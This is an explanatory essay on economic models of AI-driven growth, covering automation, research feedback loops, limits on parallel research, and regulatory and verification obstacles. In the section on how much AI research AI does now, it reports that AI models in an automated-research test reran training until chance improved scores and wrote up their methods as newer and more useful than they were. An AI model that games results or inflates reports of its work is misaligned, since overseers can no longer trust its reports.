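Jones and Tonetti first estimate how much automation contributed to growth in the past, to see how quickly it might proceed in the future. They build on a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which machines gradually take over tasks at a pace the economists assume. In that model, a few bottlenecks can hold growth down even when machines do most tasks, but growth can explode if AI fully automates both production and research.

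Jones and Tonetti let machines and people improve at different speeds. They split total factor productivity growth into two parts:

$$\text{productivity growth} = \text{baseline} + s_K \times \text{gap}$$

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and any improvement that helps machines and people equally. The gap is how much faster machines improve than people. s_K is capital's share of income. For American business from 1950 to 2023, they estimate a baseline of −0.1 percent a year and a gap of at least 3.6 percentage points. Multiplying the gap by capital's average share of income, 35 percent, gives about 1.3 points. Adding the baseline gives the 1.2 percent a year in the official data.

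Then Jones and Tonetti ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87 percent of the productivity growth would have disappeared. Machines would have become so good at their old tasks that firms would have spent almost nothing on them, and capital's share of income would have fallen to about zero instead of rising to 42 percent.

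### What their simulations predict

The simulations also include research. Better machines raise output, some of the output pays for research, and the research improves machines further, so they take over more tasks. The simulations assume that people improve at their own tasks by only 0.5 percent a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by judgement to fit the low baseline in their data.

The March 2026 version has two scenarios. In one, machines across the economy keep their historical advantage of 3.6 points a year. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 percent above the old trend. In the other, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, with an advantage of 9.5 points. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need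 people, though as with Roodman's curve, the infinity isn't a literal forecast.

The fast scenario starts with growth of 4.2 percent, twice the normal US rate. It shows what would follow if computer-like progress had spread everywhere, but not how it would spread.

The numbers have changed from version to version. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti projected income 4 percent above trend in 2040 and 19 percent above it in 2060. Slides they presented that month used a σ of 0.5 instead of 0.3. Jones's May 2026 slides seem to put the 2060 gain at 15 percent. Bayesian Investor, a blog whose author attended one of Jones's talks, reports that growth in the fast scenario now reaches 13 percent by 2040. The slow scenario is slow in every version, but these revisions make the exact percentages hard to rely on.

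What happens in the very long run depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities:

| Tasks left to people | Capital's share of income | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| A small share never goes away | Falls to zero | Falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the speed at which people improve |
| The share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Settles at about 36 percent | Depends on how strongly better machines and research reinforce each other |
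| None after some date | Rises to 100 percent | Explodes, as in the full-automation models |

In the top row, workers end up with all the income even though the economy is full of machines. Machine work has become almost free, so buyers spend nearly everything on the few things that machines can't do.

For the middle row, Jones and Tonetti derive a number Φ that measures how strongly machines, output and research reinforce each other. If Φ is above one, growth explodes. If it is below one, long-run growth is

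$$g = \frac{\Phi\, n}{1-\Phi}$$

where n is population growth, which they set at 1 percent a year. They estimate Φ at 0.95 for the slow scenario, which gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year, although the economy takes centuries to get near it. For the computer scenario, Φ is about 2. The 19 percent shouldn't be taken seriously as a number, because a small error changes it completely. If Φ were 0.90, long-run growth would be 9 percent, and at 0.97 it would be 32 percent. In January, their estimate was 1.40.

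In the slow scenario, the three possibilities look almost the same for the next 75 years. Someone watching GDP during that time couldn't tell whether the economy was heading for explosive growth or growth of half a percent.

### How reliable are σ and the automation measure?

Estimates of σ come from past economies. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 review by Gechert and colleagues that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at around 0.3. More recent studies find values between 0.4 and 0.7. These are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because part of the substitution between capital and labour happens when machines take over new tasks. There is therefore good evidence for a value well below one. But it is hard to choose between 0.3 and 0.5, and the gain from unlimited computer-based work is 19 percent at 0.3 and 50 percent at 0.5.

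The measure of past automation is much weaker. No official statistics record what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By this measure, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. That means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

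Their main finding depends on this figure. When machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on fewer tasks and produce more of each. At σ = 0.3, automation of 1.7 percent a year would raise labour's productivity by about 2.4 percent a year. The actual increase was 2.3 percent, so automation would account for all of it, leaving nothing for people getting better at their work. If ChatGPT's estimate was double the true speed of automation, automation would explain only 1.2 points of the increase, leaving 1.1 points for other improvements. The estimated minimum advantage of machines over people would then fall from 3.6 to 0.1 points a year.

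Jones and Tonetti report this test themselves, and in January they called the ChatGPT estimate the key "weak link" in their results. An error of that size is easy to imagine, since someone has to decide, for instance, what fraction of "management of the factory" machines did in 1957. If machines have had little advantage, even the slow scenario is probably too fast as an extension of the past, though the error could also go the other way.

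They also assume that firms have tended to automate the tasks where human work was most expensive. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at things people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at things people find easy, such as walking. The assumption seems reasonable for the past, but it may be less true of AI systems that learn from human examples.

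### Is the speed of automation just an assumption?

Critics accept much of this as an account of the past but doubt that we can learn much about AI from it. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) observes that a growth economist from ten years ago would have recognised every part of the model. Its parameters come from decades when AI did very little, and AI might change them, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier work.

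The model also spreads new ideas across all tasks in a fixed pattern, but Coey expects firms to aim research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are highest. This is a good point, but firms have always had that incentive, and the automation rate for American business has still been around 2 percent a year since 1950, with a slight slowdown since 2000. Coey's argument would change the forecast only if AI made removing bottlenecks easier, not just more profitable.

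Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment, and letting AI help people with the tasks they keep. This help would matter most if some tasks always needed people. For example, if AI advice let a nurse care for 2 percent more patients each year, growth in the top row of the table above would not have to fall to 0.5 percent.

The blog Bayesian Investor predicts that robots able to do general work as well as a typical person will arrive around 2030, and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Part of its evidence is that the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by the research group METR, has risen quickly. METR measured work on computers, and the blog itself extends the trend to physical work. But the blog is right that once machines can do all the necessary human work, the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks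 no longer matters.

Jones and Tonetti's equations can show how much faster automation would have to be. If capital's share of income stays constant, growth in income per person is roughly

$$g \approx 0.005 + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

where x is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. To reach 30 percent growth, or a continuous rate of 0.262, x would have to be about 0.18 at σ = 0.3. The remaining human tasks would then halve in less than four years. At the historical rate, halving them takes about 40 years, and in the computer industry it took about 17. So explosive growth before full automation would require the whole economy to automate more than four times as fast as the fastest industry in their data.

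Jones and Tonetti have not replied directly to these two critics, but the March paper partly answers them. It describes the two scenarios as extremes and the likely transition as a mix of the two. Jones also thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Jones expects growth to speed up a great deal only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

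Both scenarios use the same σ, yet growth is 2.5 percent in 2075 in one and explodes before 2060 in the other. The speed at which machines improve therefore matters at least as much as the weak links, and past data can't show how fast AI and robots will improve. The slow scenario is a good estimate of growth if AI turns out to be like earlier automation, but it gives little reason to think AI will be.

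### Where the human tasks are

Jones and Tonetti's simulations have only one kind of output, which people can consume, invest or spend on research. A weak link anywhere therefore slows everything. For example, if kindergartens need human teachers, the simulated economy also makes fewer robots.

Robot factories don't need kindergarten teachers, which is why machines can multiply quickly in Trammell and Korinek's example even though consumer goods still require people. So it matters a great deal whether the tasks that still need people are part of making capital goods.

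Suppose each new robot needs 20 hours of work that only people can do, and 10 million people do this work for 2,000 hours a year each. They can finish at most a billion robots a year. If the country starts with 10 million robots and their number doubles every year, the limit has no effect for seven years, by which time there are 1.28 billion. After that, the country can add only a billion a year, so the number of robots grows by 78 percent in the eighth year, 44 percent in the ninth and about 10 percent in the seventeenth, even if none wear out. But if people are needed for a consumer service instead of for making robots, the number of robots can keep doubling, although GDP will grow more slowly as spending shifts towards that service.

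Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep these tasks for several decades: caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Only the wiring and perhaps the negotiation have much to do with building factories, and a new factory is easier to wire than an old house because its designers can plan for robots. Bayesian Investor makes a similar argument and predicts that the weak links after 2030 will be things like energy supply.

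Construction would be the most important exception. It is slow-moving and is the largest industry in Binder's fastest-growing economy, at almost a fifth of output. If robots could run factories but not build them, the expansion would depend on the number of builders. People could leave other jobs to become builders, which would help for a while, but the number of new factories would eventually stop rising.

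### Work that growth doesn't need

Restrepo takes this distinction further by dividing all work into two types. Bottleneck work is essential to growth because output can't keep rising unless the economy does more of it or it becomes infinitely valuable. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay the same in amount, and its value can stay within bounds, while output grows without limit. Possible examples are crafts, hospitality, design and the work of academic economists.

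In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task, including professional sport, is a bottleneck when σ is below one. This is hard to believe of a whole economy, since steel production could still rise even if the number of football matches stayed the same for a century.

Restrepo assumes that AI and the machines it controls can do any work with a finite amount of computing, and that computing capacity keeps growing. Under these assumptions, every bottleneck is eventually automated. Suppose machines did only the bottleneck tasks they were best at and people did the rest. As computing grew, machine work would become plentiful and human work relatively scarce. At some point, it would be worth using computing even for tasks that machines did very inefficiently. Countries that trade can normally each specialise in what they do relatively well, but such specialisation can't last when one side keeps growing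 and needs more of everything.

If all work is bottleneck work, output approaches

$$Y = A\,(Q + H)$$

where Q is the economy's computing capacity, H is the amount of computing it would take to do all the work people do, and A is the output from each unit of computing. This has the same additive form as the simplest full-automation model. In the long run, output grows as fast as computing capacity. The world's capacity rose about a thousandfold from 1980 to 2007, or 29 percent a year.

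That figure is a poor forecast of growth. Much of the increase came from better chips, and Thompson and colleagues show that the yearly improvement in ordinary processors fell from 52 percent around 2000 to 4 percent by 2015–2018. The parallel chips that AI uses kept improving for longer. Physical work also needs robots and energy, which Restrepo includes in Q where necessary. For such work, how fast the number of factories and power plants can grow is a better guide than the history of computing.

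Workers in this economy still earn wages, but the cost of doing the same work by machine limits their pay. If 15 dollars of computing and robot time can do what a cook does in an hour, nobody needs to pay a cook more than 15 dollars an hour. People may keep doing supplementary work, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating. Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's case with permanent weak links it rises to 100 percent. The results differ only because Jones and Tonetti allow for essential tasks that no machine can ever do, and Restrepo rules them out.

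Restrepo defends this assumption by arguing that enough computing can make up for the lack of a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and doubts that many people would insist on a human one. Thompson and colleagues disagree about some work, such as sport. They think sport has value because human beings struggle and achieve something, so they don't think any amount of computing could replace an athlete. But they add that output can rise without limit even if machines can't do everything, as long as the tasks machines can do are enough by themselves to sustain that growth.

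There are more serious doubts about timing. Machines may be able to do a task long before it is worth using them. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Svanberg and others, which estimated that for decades, people would remain cheaper for much of the work that computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automating it halved every year. General-purpose AI might spread its development costs over far more tasks than a vision system built for one job, so the delay could be much shorter. Restrepo's result holds however long the delay is, so it can't be used to predict whether the last bottleneck will disappear in ten years or a hundred.

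## How much could automated research add?

AI systems that do research could speed up growth by finding better ways to make things, but by much less than in proportion to their number. If the world had a hundred times as much research effort as it does now, the equation growth economists normally use implies that technology would be two to three times better after ten years than on its present path. Research on AI itself could go faster, because better AI also means more researchers, but current estimates don't settle whether that would make progress accelerate.

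Better methods can raise the maximum growth rate, but extra machine workers can't. In the one-good economy described earlier, building more factories of the same kind leaves the maximum at 0.59 per year. If researchers found a way to make the same output with half the machines, it would rise to 1/0.75 − 0.08 = 1.25 per year.

### The idea equation

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the standard equation for how research improves technology. Written as a growth rate, it is

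$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \delta\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

A is the level of technology and Ȧ is how much it improves in a year, so the left side is technology's growth rate. R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is 0.5, doubling effort raises it by only 41 percent. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

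Because of β, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Doubling research effort once speeds up progress for a while, and then growth falls back to its old rate, with technology at a higher level than it would otherwise have reached. The size of this gain depends on λ/β. At Erdil and Besiroglu's value of 0.32, it is 25 percent.

The table applies the equation to larger increases. It assumes that technology would otherwise improve by 1.2 percent a year, as it has in American business since 1950. The level of technology is given as a multiple of the level it would have reached on that trend.

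| Research effort, as a multiple of the old path | After ten years, λ = 1 | After ten years, λ = 0.5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

Even the hundredfold case with no duplication averages about 13 percent a year over the decade, well short of explosive growth. But the table is based on a single jump in research effort. If better technology kept adding researchers, growth could keep speeding up.

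### When better AI means more researchers

If AI does all AI research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A to the power λ − β. Progress speeds up if λ/β is above one and slows down if below one.

Most estimates for software are far above the 0.32 for the whole economy. Those Tadepalli collects include 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models. If λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the tenth doubling takes about four months at a ratio of 1.2 and more than three and a half years at 0.83.

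Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, doubts that extra copies of a weak AI can always make up for its lack of ability. The usual equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than the field's leading scientists. In Tadepalli's version, AI must therefore both produce more research from each unit of computing and take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that they don't hold everything else back. The slower of these two improvements determines whether progress accelerates.

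Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate for taking over tasks is 3.45, well above it. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and in 49 percent of them AI progress kept accelerating with no extra chips or people. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. It reflects how poorly anyone has measured efficiency. Progress accelerated in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments and for training new models, so it is probably too favourable to acceleration.

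A runaway improvement in software would also add little to growth once the economy was fully automated. In Binder's fully automated economy, the cost of robots and computing lowers the maximum growth rate by only 0.06 per year, so making AI workers free could add no more than that. Smarter software could matter far more by bringing about full automation sooner. After that, AI researchers would have to improve chips, factories and power plants to raise growth much further.

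### Research fields that improve one another

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model these connections. One of the four, Tom Davidson, wrote the 2021 report on explosive growth, and another, Anton Korinek, now works at the AI company Anthropic. In their model, software research, hardware research and the rest of the economy each have their own diminishing returns, but progress in one helps the others. Better chips run more AI researchers, who improve both software and the next chips. Davidson and colleagues call this the technological feedback loop. In a second, economic loop, better technology raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

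The technological and economic loops can together make growth explosive even if each is too weak to do so alone. In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose each 1 percent improvement in technology leads to a further 0.7 percent through the technological loop. An initial 1 percent improvement then adds 0.7 percent, then 0.49 percent, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 percent. If the economic loop adds another 0.2 percent for each 1 percent, the total rises to 10 percent. If the two loops together add 1 percent or more for each 1 percent, the rounds never shrink and growth becomes explosive.

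The example also shows why growth responds so unevenly to automation. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson and colleagues report that automating 8 percent of tasks in every sector would double the long-run growth rate, and automating 13 percent would make growth explosive. Tasks in hardware research count for several times as much as tasks in making final goods, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in hardware than in other fields.

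In the most striking simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere. The model reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years.

### What the six-year result assumes

The most important assumption is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one. Suppose tasks that earn 5 percent of income became a thousand times more plentiful. With an elasticity of one, output would rise by 41 percent and would keep rising as those tasks became more plentiful. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, output could never rise by more than about 2 percent. The 13 percent threshold depends on the same assumption.

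The simulation also starts with software research fully automated, and Davidson and colleagues set its speed to match recent trends in AI. The world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. Growth in the stock of computing depends on the chip plants and power stations that are already struggling to keep up.

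Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter, but reply that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, because each remaining bottleneck is then short-lived. They also say that an economy just past the threshold might need many decades to reach the singularity, and that their results show only that explosive growth is possible.

The reply is right about tasks that are slow because people do them, and Jones and Tonetti's equations have the same property. But the six-year figure comes from the version without bottlenecks, so it isn't a forecast for an economy that has them. The reply also doesn't cover the steps in research that are slow whether people or AI do them.

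### Research that more workers can't speed up

In the table's hundredfold case with λ at 1, technology would improve by about 65 percent in the first year. That is hard to believe, since factories would have to design, build and test the improvements in that time. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell argues that growth models go wrong here because they assume that enough researchers could make research go arbitrarily fast. He gives the example of a robot factory, whose productivity no number of today's engineers could double in ten minutes.

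Trammell's model caps the amount of research effort that can be used at a given time, and researchers beyond that cap add nothing. This is a stricter limit than a low λ, because with λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers still make progress a thousand times as fast.

One reason for the maximum is that experiments often depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose each round of a project takes 20 days of thinking and programming and then 10 days of running an experiment. Even if AI did the thinking and programming instantly, a round would still take 10 days, so the project would go at most three times as fast. A laboratory with more chips could try a hundred variants in each round, which might reduce the number of rounds, but it couldn't start the next round before the results came in. Crop trials have the same limit, because each one takes a growing season. Benjamin Jones, who worked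 with Aghion on the 2019 growth model, made such slow steps central to a 2025 analysis of AI in research.

How much a million AI researchers could add also depends on how well they coordinate. They would need to avoid repeating one another's work, and to learn from and combine their results. Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

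Better tools can raise the maximum. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would let engineers test many changes at once, and faster chips shorten each experiment. What happens after research is automated therefore depends on how quickly these tools improve:

| Improvement in tools for dividing up research | Effect of automating research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | Growth explodes, as in the usual models |
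| Slower than research effort, but faster than technology in general | Growth explodes more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain steady growth | Growth may be faster but doesn't keep accelerating |

Trammell still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion, partly because AI researchers can start with the same knowledge and share every experiment log, which should make them much easier to coordinate than people. But hardly anyone has measured how quickly the maximum rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. Until someone does this, timelines such as the six-year one leave out a limit that could be decisive.

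### How much AI research AI does now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

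If these tasks were typical of all AI research and the agents did their share instantly, research would go about 1.9 times as fast (1 / (1 − 0.46)). The true gain is probably smaller, since researchers choose which tasks to hand over and have to check the results.

The trend in agents' failure rate matters more than its level. The share of tasks that agents failed fell from 77 to 54 percent in seven months, a pace that would cut it by almost half each year. That seems well above the roughly 18 percent a year that explosive growth would require across the whole economy in Jones and Tonetti's model, but Tadepalli's model implies a decline of more than 90 percent a year. Tadepalli relies on METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and estimates that each doubling removes about 60 percent of the work left to people. The two measures aren't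 strictly comparable, but the gap is a reason to doubt Tadepalli's generous estimate of how fast AI takes over tasks.

Tasks of a few hours also leave out the choice of what to study. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two AI models to invent a new training method. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI-chip time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method people had recently published, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had never seen that method.

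OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and seems to have done so by copying older techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave a better score, and their write-ups made the methods sound newer and more useful than they were. People therefore had to check everything, which reduces the time saved.

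Newer models, which had probably seen the published method in training, also failed to match it. This suggests that models still struggle both to come up with research ideas and to carry them out. The test covers only one method, though, and Owen and Bye say that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a similar test in which agents lacked creativity and judgement.

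By late 2026, AI was doing a large and fast-growing share of the routine work of AI research, but it was not yet doing research independently. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, so further progress may be harder to track.

### Research or ordinary work?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work, and much less from research. Research employs few people, and much past growth came from adding capital. They also argued that an AI able to replace researchers completely could also do most other jobs, so the effects of general automation would appear first.

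Doubling the whole workforce, along with its machines and buildings, would double output. The idea equation implies that output would eventually rise by only about 40 percent if just the number of researchers doubled, once capital had adjusted to the better technology. Half of the improvement in technology would take around 15 years to arrive, even if researchers never duplicated each other's work.

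But only about one in a hundred American workers is a researcher, so an additional researcher would add roughly 40 times as much as an additional ordinary worker. If AI labour is scarce at first, research is a very good use for it, as long as its owners can wait for the returns and can earn enough from ideas that others will copy. Davidson and colleagues' finding about hardware research supports the same conclusion. AI research also needs few robots, so AI could take it over while people still did most physical work, which weakens Erdil and Barnett's argument about timing.

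After full automation, ordinary work would contribute more to growth relative to research. An economy growing at 0.32 per year, Binder's estimate after allowing for consumption and construction lags, would grow about 25-fold in ten years using only known methods. A hundredfold increase in research effort would make technology at most three times better over the same period. That would still matter a great deal, because machines that produced three times as much could also build copies of themselves much faster. But most of the first tenfold increase in physical output would probably come from building more of what engineers already know how to build.

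## How could firms, rules and public resistance slow deployment?

Even when machines can do a job cheaply, firms may not be ready to use them, the law may require a person to do it, and people who stand to lose may object. These obstacles could delay rapid growth by years, and by decades in some heavily regulated industries. They are less likely to prevent it, unless they limit how much an economy can build each year as well as making each project take longer.

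Suppose a power plant takes four years to get permits and one year to build. Robots that could build it overnight would save only one of the five years.

| What changes | Permits | Building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 1 year | 5 years |
| Robots build instantly | 4 years | none | 4 years |
| Permits take half as long | 2 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| Both | 2 years | none | 2 years |

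A long wait for permits doesn't always slow growth, though. If developers can apply years in advance, each year's new plants can use permits they requested four years earlier. But at Binder's rate of 0.59 per year, an economy grows more than tenfold in four years, so developers would have to apply today for over ten times as many plants as they are now building.

The wait for permits slows growth much more if firms can't apply until they have produced the output that pays for a project, because it then acts like a very long construction lag. In the one-good formula with a half-year lag, the continuous growth rate is 0.70 per year, and adding a four-year wait for permits lowers it to 0.28. At that rate, output still grows just over 30 percent in twelve months, before allowing for wear.

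A fixed limit on the number of approvals slows growth the most. If an office can approve only 100 plants a year, the country can't add more than that, no matter how many robots it has, so its growth rate falls as the economy gets larger.

### Firms have to reorganise

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and did not reach half until around 1920. The motors worked well, but factories were laid out for steam. A steam engine drove every machine through one long rotating shaft, and at first owners replaced the engine with a large motor. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work. That often meant building a new factory.

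Measured productivity can even fall during such a change. A firm with 100 workers might assign 10 of them to redesign its work for two years. Output drops by 10 percent while the payroll stays the same, so for two years the statistics show only a loss. If the new process then raises output to 30 percent above its original level, the firm makes up the lost output within eight months. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. They estimated that counting firms' hidden investments in using computers and software would put US productivity in 2017 about 16 percent above the official figure.

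The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI after a few years of disappointing productivity. But people could use it to defend almost any technology, since weak productivity could mean either that firms are investing for later or that the technology doesn't help much.

Two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect AI to follow the pattern of older technologies. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates inventing AI methods from developing products, deciding to use them, and spreading them more widely, which may require new kinds of firms, norms and laws. A chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people almost as soon as it exists, but that speeds up only part of the process. Their newsletter of the same name gives a recent example in which the model alone was not enough. OpenAI sent engineers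 to work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on advice about pesticides.

There is also evidence that good methods have been spreading more slowly between firms. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study by Teresa Fort and colleagues using more than four decades of data on American businesses. They found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before and turn them into growth about as well, but that growth has weakened for reasons common to all firms. This challenges the view that ideas are getting harder to find, which underlies the idea equation, and suggests that a large increase in AI research might achieve less than the equation implies.

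Fort's study doesn't identify the common causes, but the think tank suggests that firms are copying the best firms more slowly, the labour supply is growing more slowly, and established companies are using political influence to keep out competitors. AI labour would directly relieve the slowdown in labour supply. The other two causes could persist, and companies that keep out rivals today would have even more reason to keep out one with no wage bill.

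### Someone has to check the work

If a person needs ten hours to write a report and AI writes it in a minute, the time saved depends on how long someone takes to check the report. If checking takes two hours, one person can handle five times as many reports as before, and an AI that wrote a hundred times faster would barely increase that number.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking AI's work will become the main limit on growth. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but verifying the result still depends on people's time and experience. They point out that AI first became popular for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can judge in seconds. Longer and riskier work is much harder to judge, as with the exaggerated write-ups in Epoch AI's test of automated research.

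A firm can also skip the check. Suppose checking an AI-written contract costs 100 dollars, and one contract in a hundred contains a mistake that causes 50,000 dollars of damage. Without checks, damage averages 500 dollars per contract, so checking is worth it. But if the firm pays only a tenth of the damage and its customers bear the rest, it saves money by not checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that measured output could then rise while hidden harm accumulates.

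If liability law makes a firm pay the full 500 dollars in damage, the firm will check the AI's work, and AI will spread more slowly but do less harm. Insurance could then speed up adoption again, because a firm that can buy cover at a known price doesn't have to fear being ruined by one mistake. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to compete by guaranteeing the results of AI work.

They raise two problems that time alone won't solve. People learn to judge work by doing the simpler parts of it, so automating junior jobs reduces the number of future experts. And using one AI to check another can create false confidence if both make the same mistakes.

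The argument is theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues treat human checking as far more rigid than it is in some industries. An instrument can measure a gearbox to a few thousandths of a millimetre, and a test bench can run it until it breaks. Verification will probably hold back medicine, law and management much more than the production of steel and machine tools, although someone must still be held responsible for serious factory accidents.

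### Laws that require a person

Legal work is the best-documented example of rules slowing deployment. AI can already draft many legal documents, but the law restricts who may offer them. In most US debt-collection cases, the person being sued loses by not responding. New York created a tick-box response form, but it uses terms such as "laches", a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay. Upsolve, a non-profit, trained volunteers to explain the form and asked a court to protect them from rules against practising law without a licence. A federal judge agreed, but an appeals court overturned that protection (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026, *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*).

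A chatbot could explain the same form at almost no cost, but nobody knows whether that would be legal. LegalZoom, which automates routine paperwork, has faced legal challenges to its service for years. Customers sued it in Missouri in 2011, North Carolina's bar obtained conditions on its business in 2015, trademark lawyers sued it in California in 2017, and a customer in New Jersey brought a class action in 2024. The rules didn't stop LegalZoom from automating this work, but they made doing so slower and riskier, and a small company might have given up.

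Allowing people to use AI for legal work might still not make justice cheaper. In a lawsuit, each side needs better work than its opponent, so if AI makes both sides ten times as productive, both may produce ten times as much. Curl and colleagues compare this with the arrival of digital documents, which should have made evidence easier to find. But one trade association estimated that the parties exchanged more than a thousand pages for every page shown at trial. Among the largest US companies, average litigation costs rose from 66 million dollars in 2000 to 115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues accept that the evidence is too weak to show that digitisation caused the rise.

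This argument doesn't apply to legal work with no opposing side, such as writing wills. A reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology described a friend who had a chatbot prepare a document and then paid a lawyer a fraction of the usual fee to review it. In reply, the newsletter agreed that AI will probably make such work cheaper.

### Trials and permits take time

Drug approval could slow AI's effects in medicine. The economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, imagines AI producing good ideas for drugs ten times as fast. He argues that the rate of approval would set the limit until the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changes how it works.

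Clinical trials take up most of the time needed to get a new drug approved, commonly six years or more. The FDA aims to complete a standard review in about ten months, so instant review would save less than a year. Some of the trial time is unavoidable, because finding out whether patients survive for two years takes two years. Trials are also expensive. Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, cites a rise in the cost per patient from $10,000 to $500,000 and blames most of it on the way the industry works. Testing ten drugs on 1,000 patients each would cost $100 million at the old price and $5 billion at the new one.

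But AI could increase the number of successful drugs without shortening trials. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. If AI chose candidates that were twice as likely to work, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines. Cowen's bottleneck therefore limits the number of tests more than the number of useful discoveries.

Grid connections matter far more than drugs for the industrial growth that Binder calculates, because electricity would probably run short first. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, up from less than two years in 2008. This includes construction, but developers spent much of the time waiting for grid operators to study each new plant's effect on the network and for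 agreement on who would pay for upgrades. If new plants had to wait that long after full automation, the first doubling of electricity would take longer than the four to five years in Binder's central case. Firms can avoid part of the delay by generating power on site, as some data-centre developers already do.

### People who lose from automation resist it

In 2024, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike and demanded a complete ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries at ports. They didn't get the ban, but they did win protection against new fully automated equipment, as Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* Their contract, which members approved in 2025, raises wages by about 62 percent and runs until 2030, so it guarantees a delay of six years at most, unless the union wins the same terms again.

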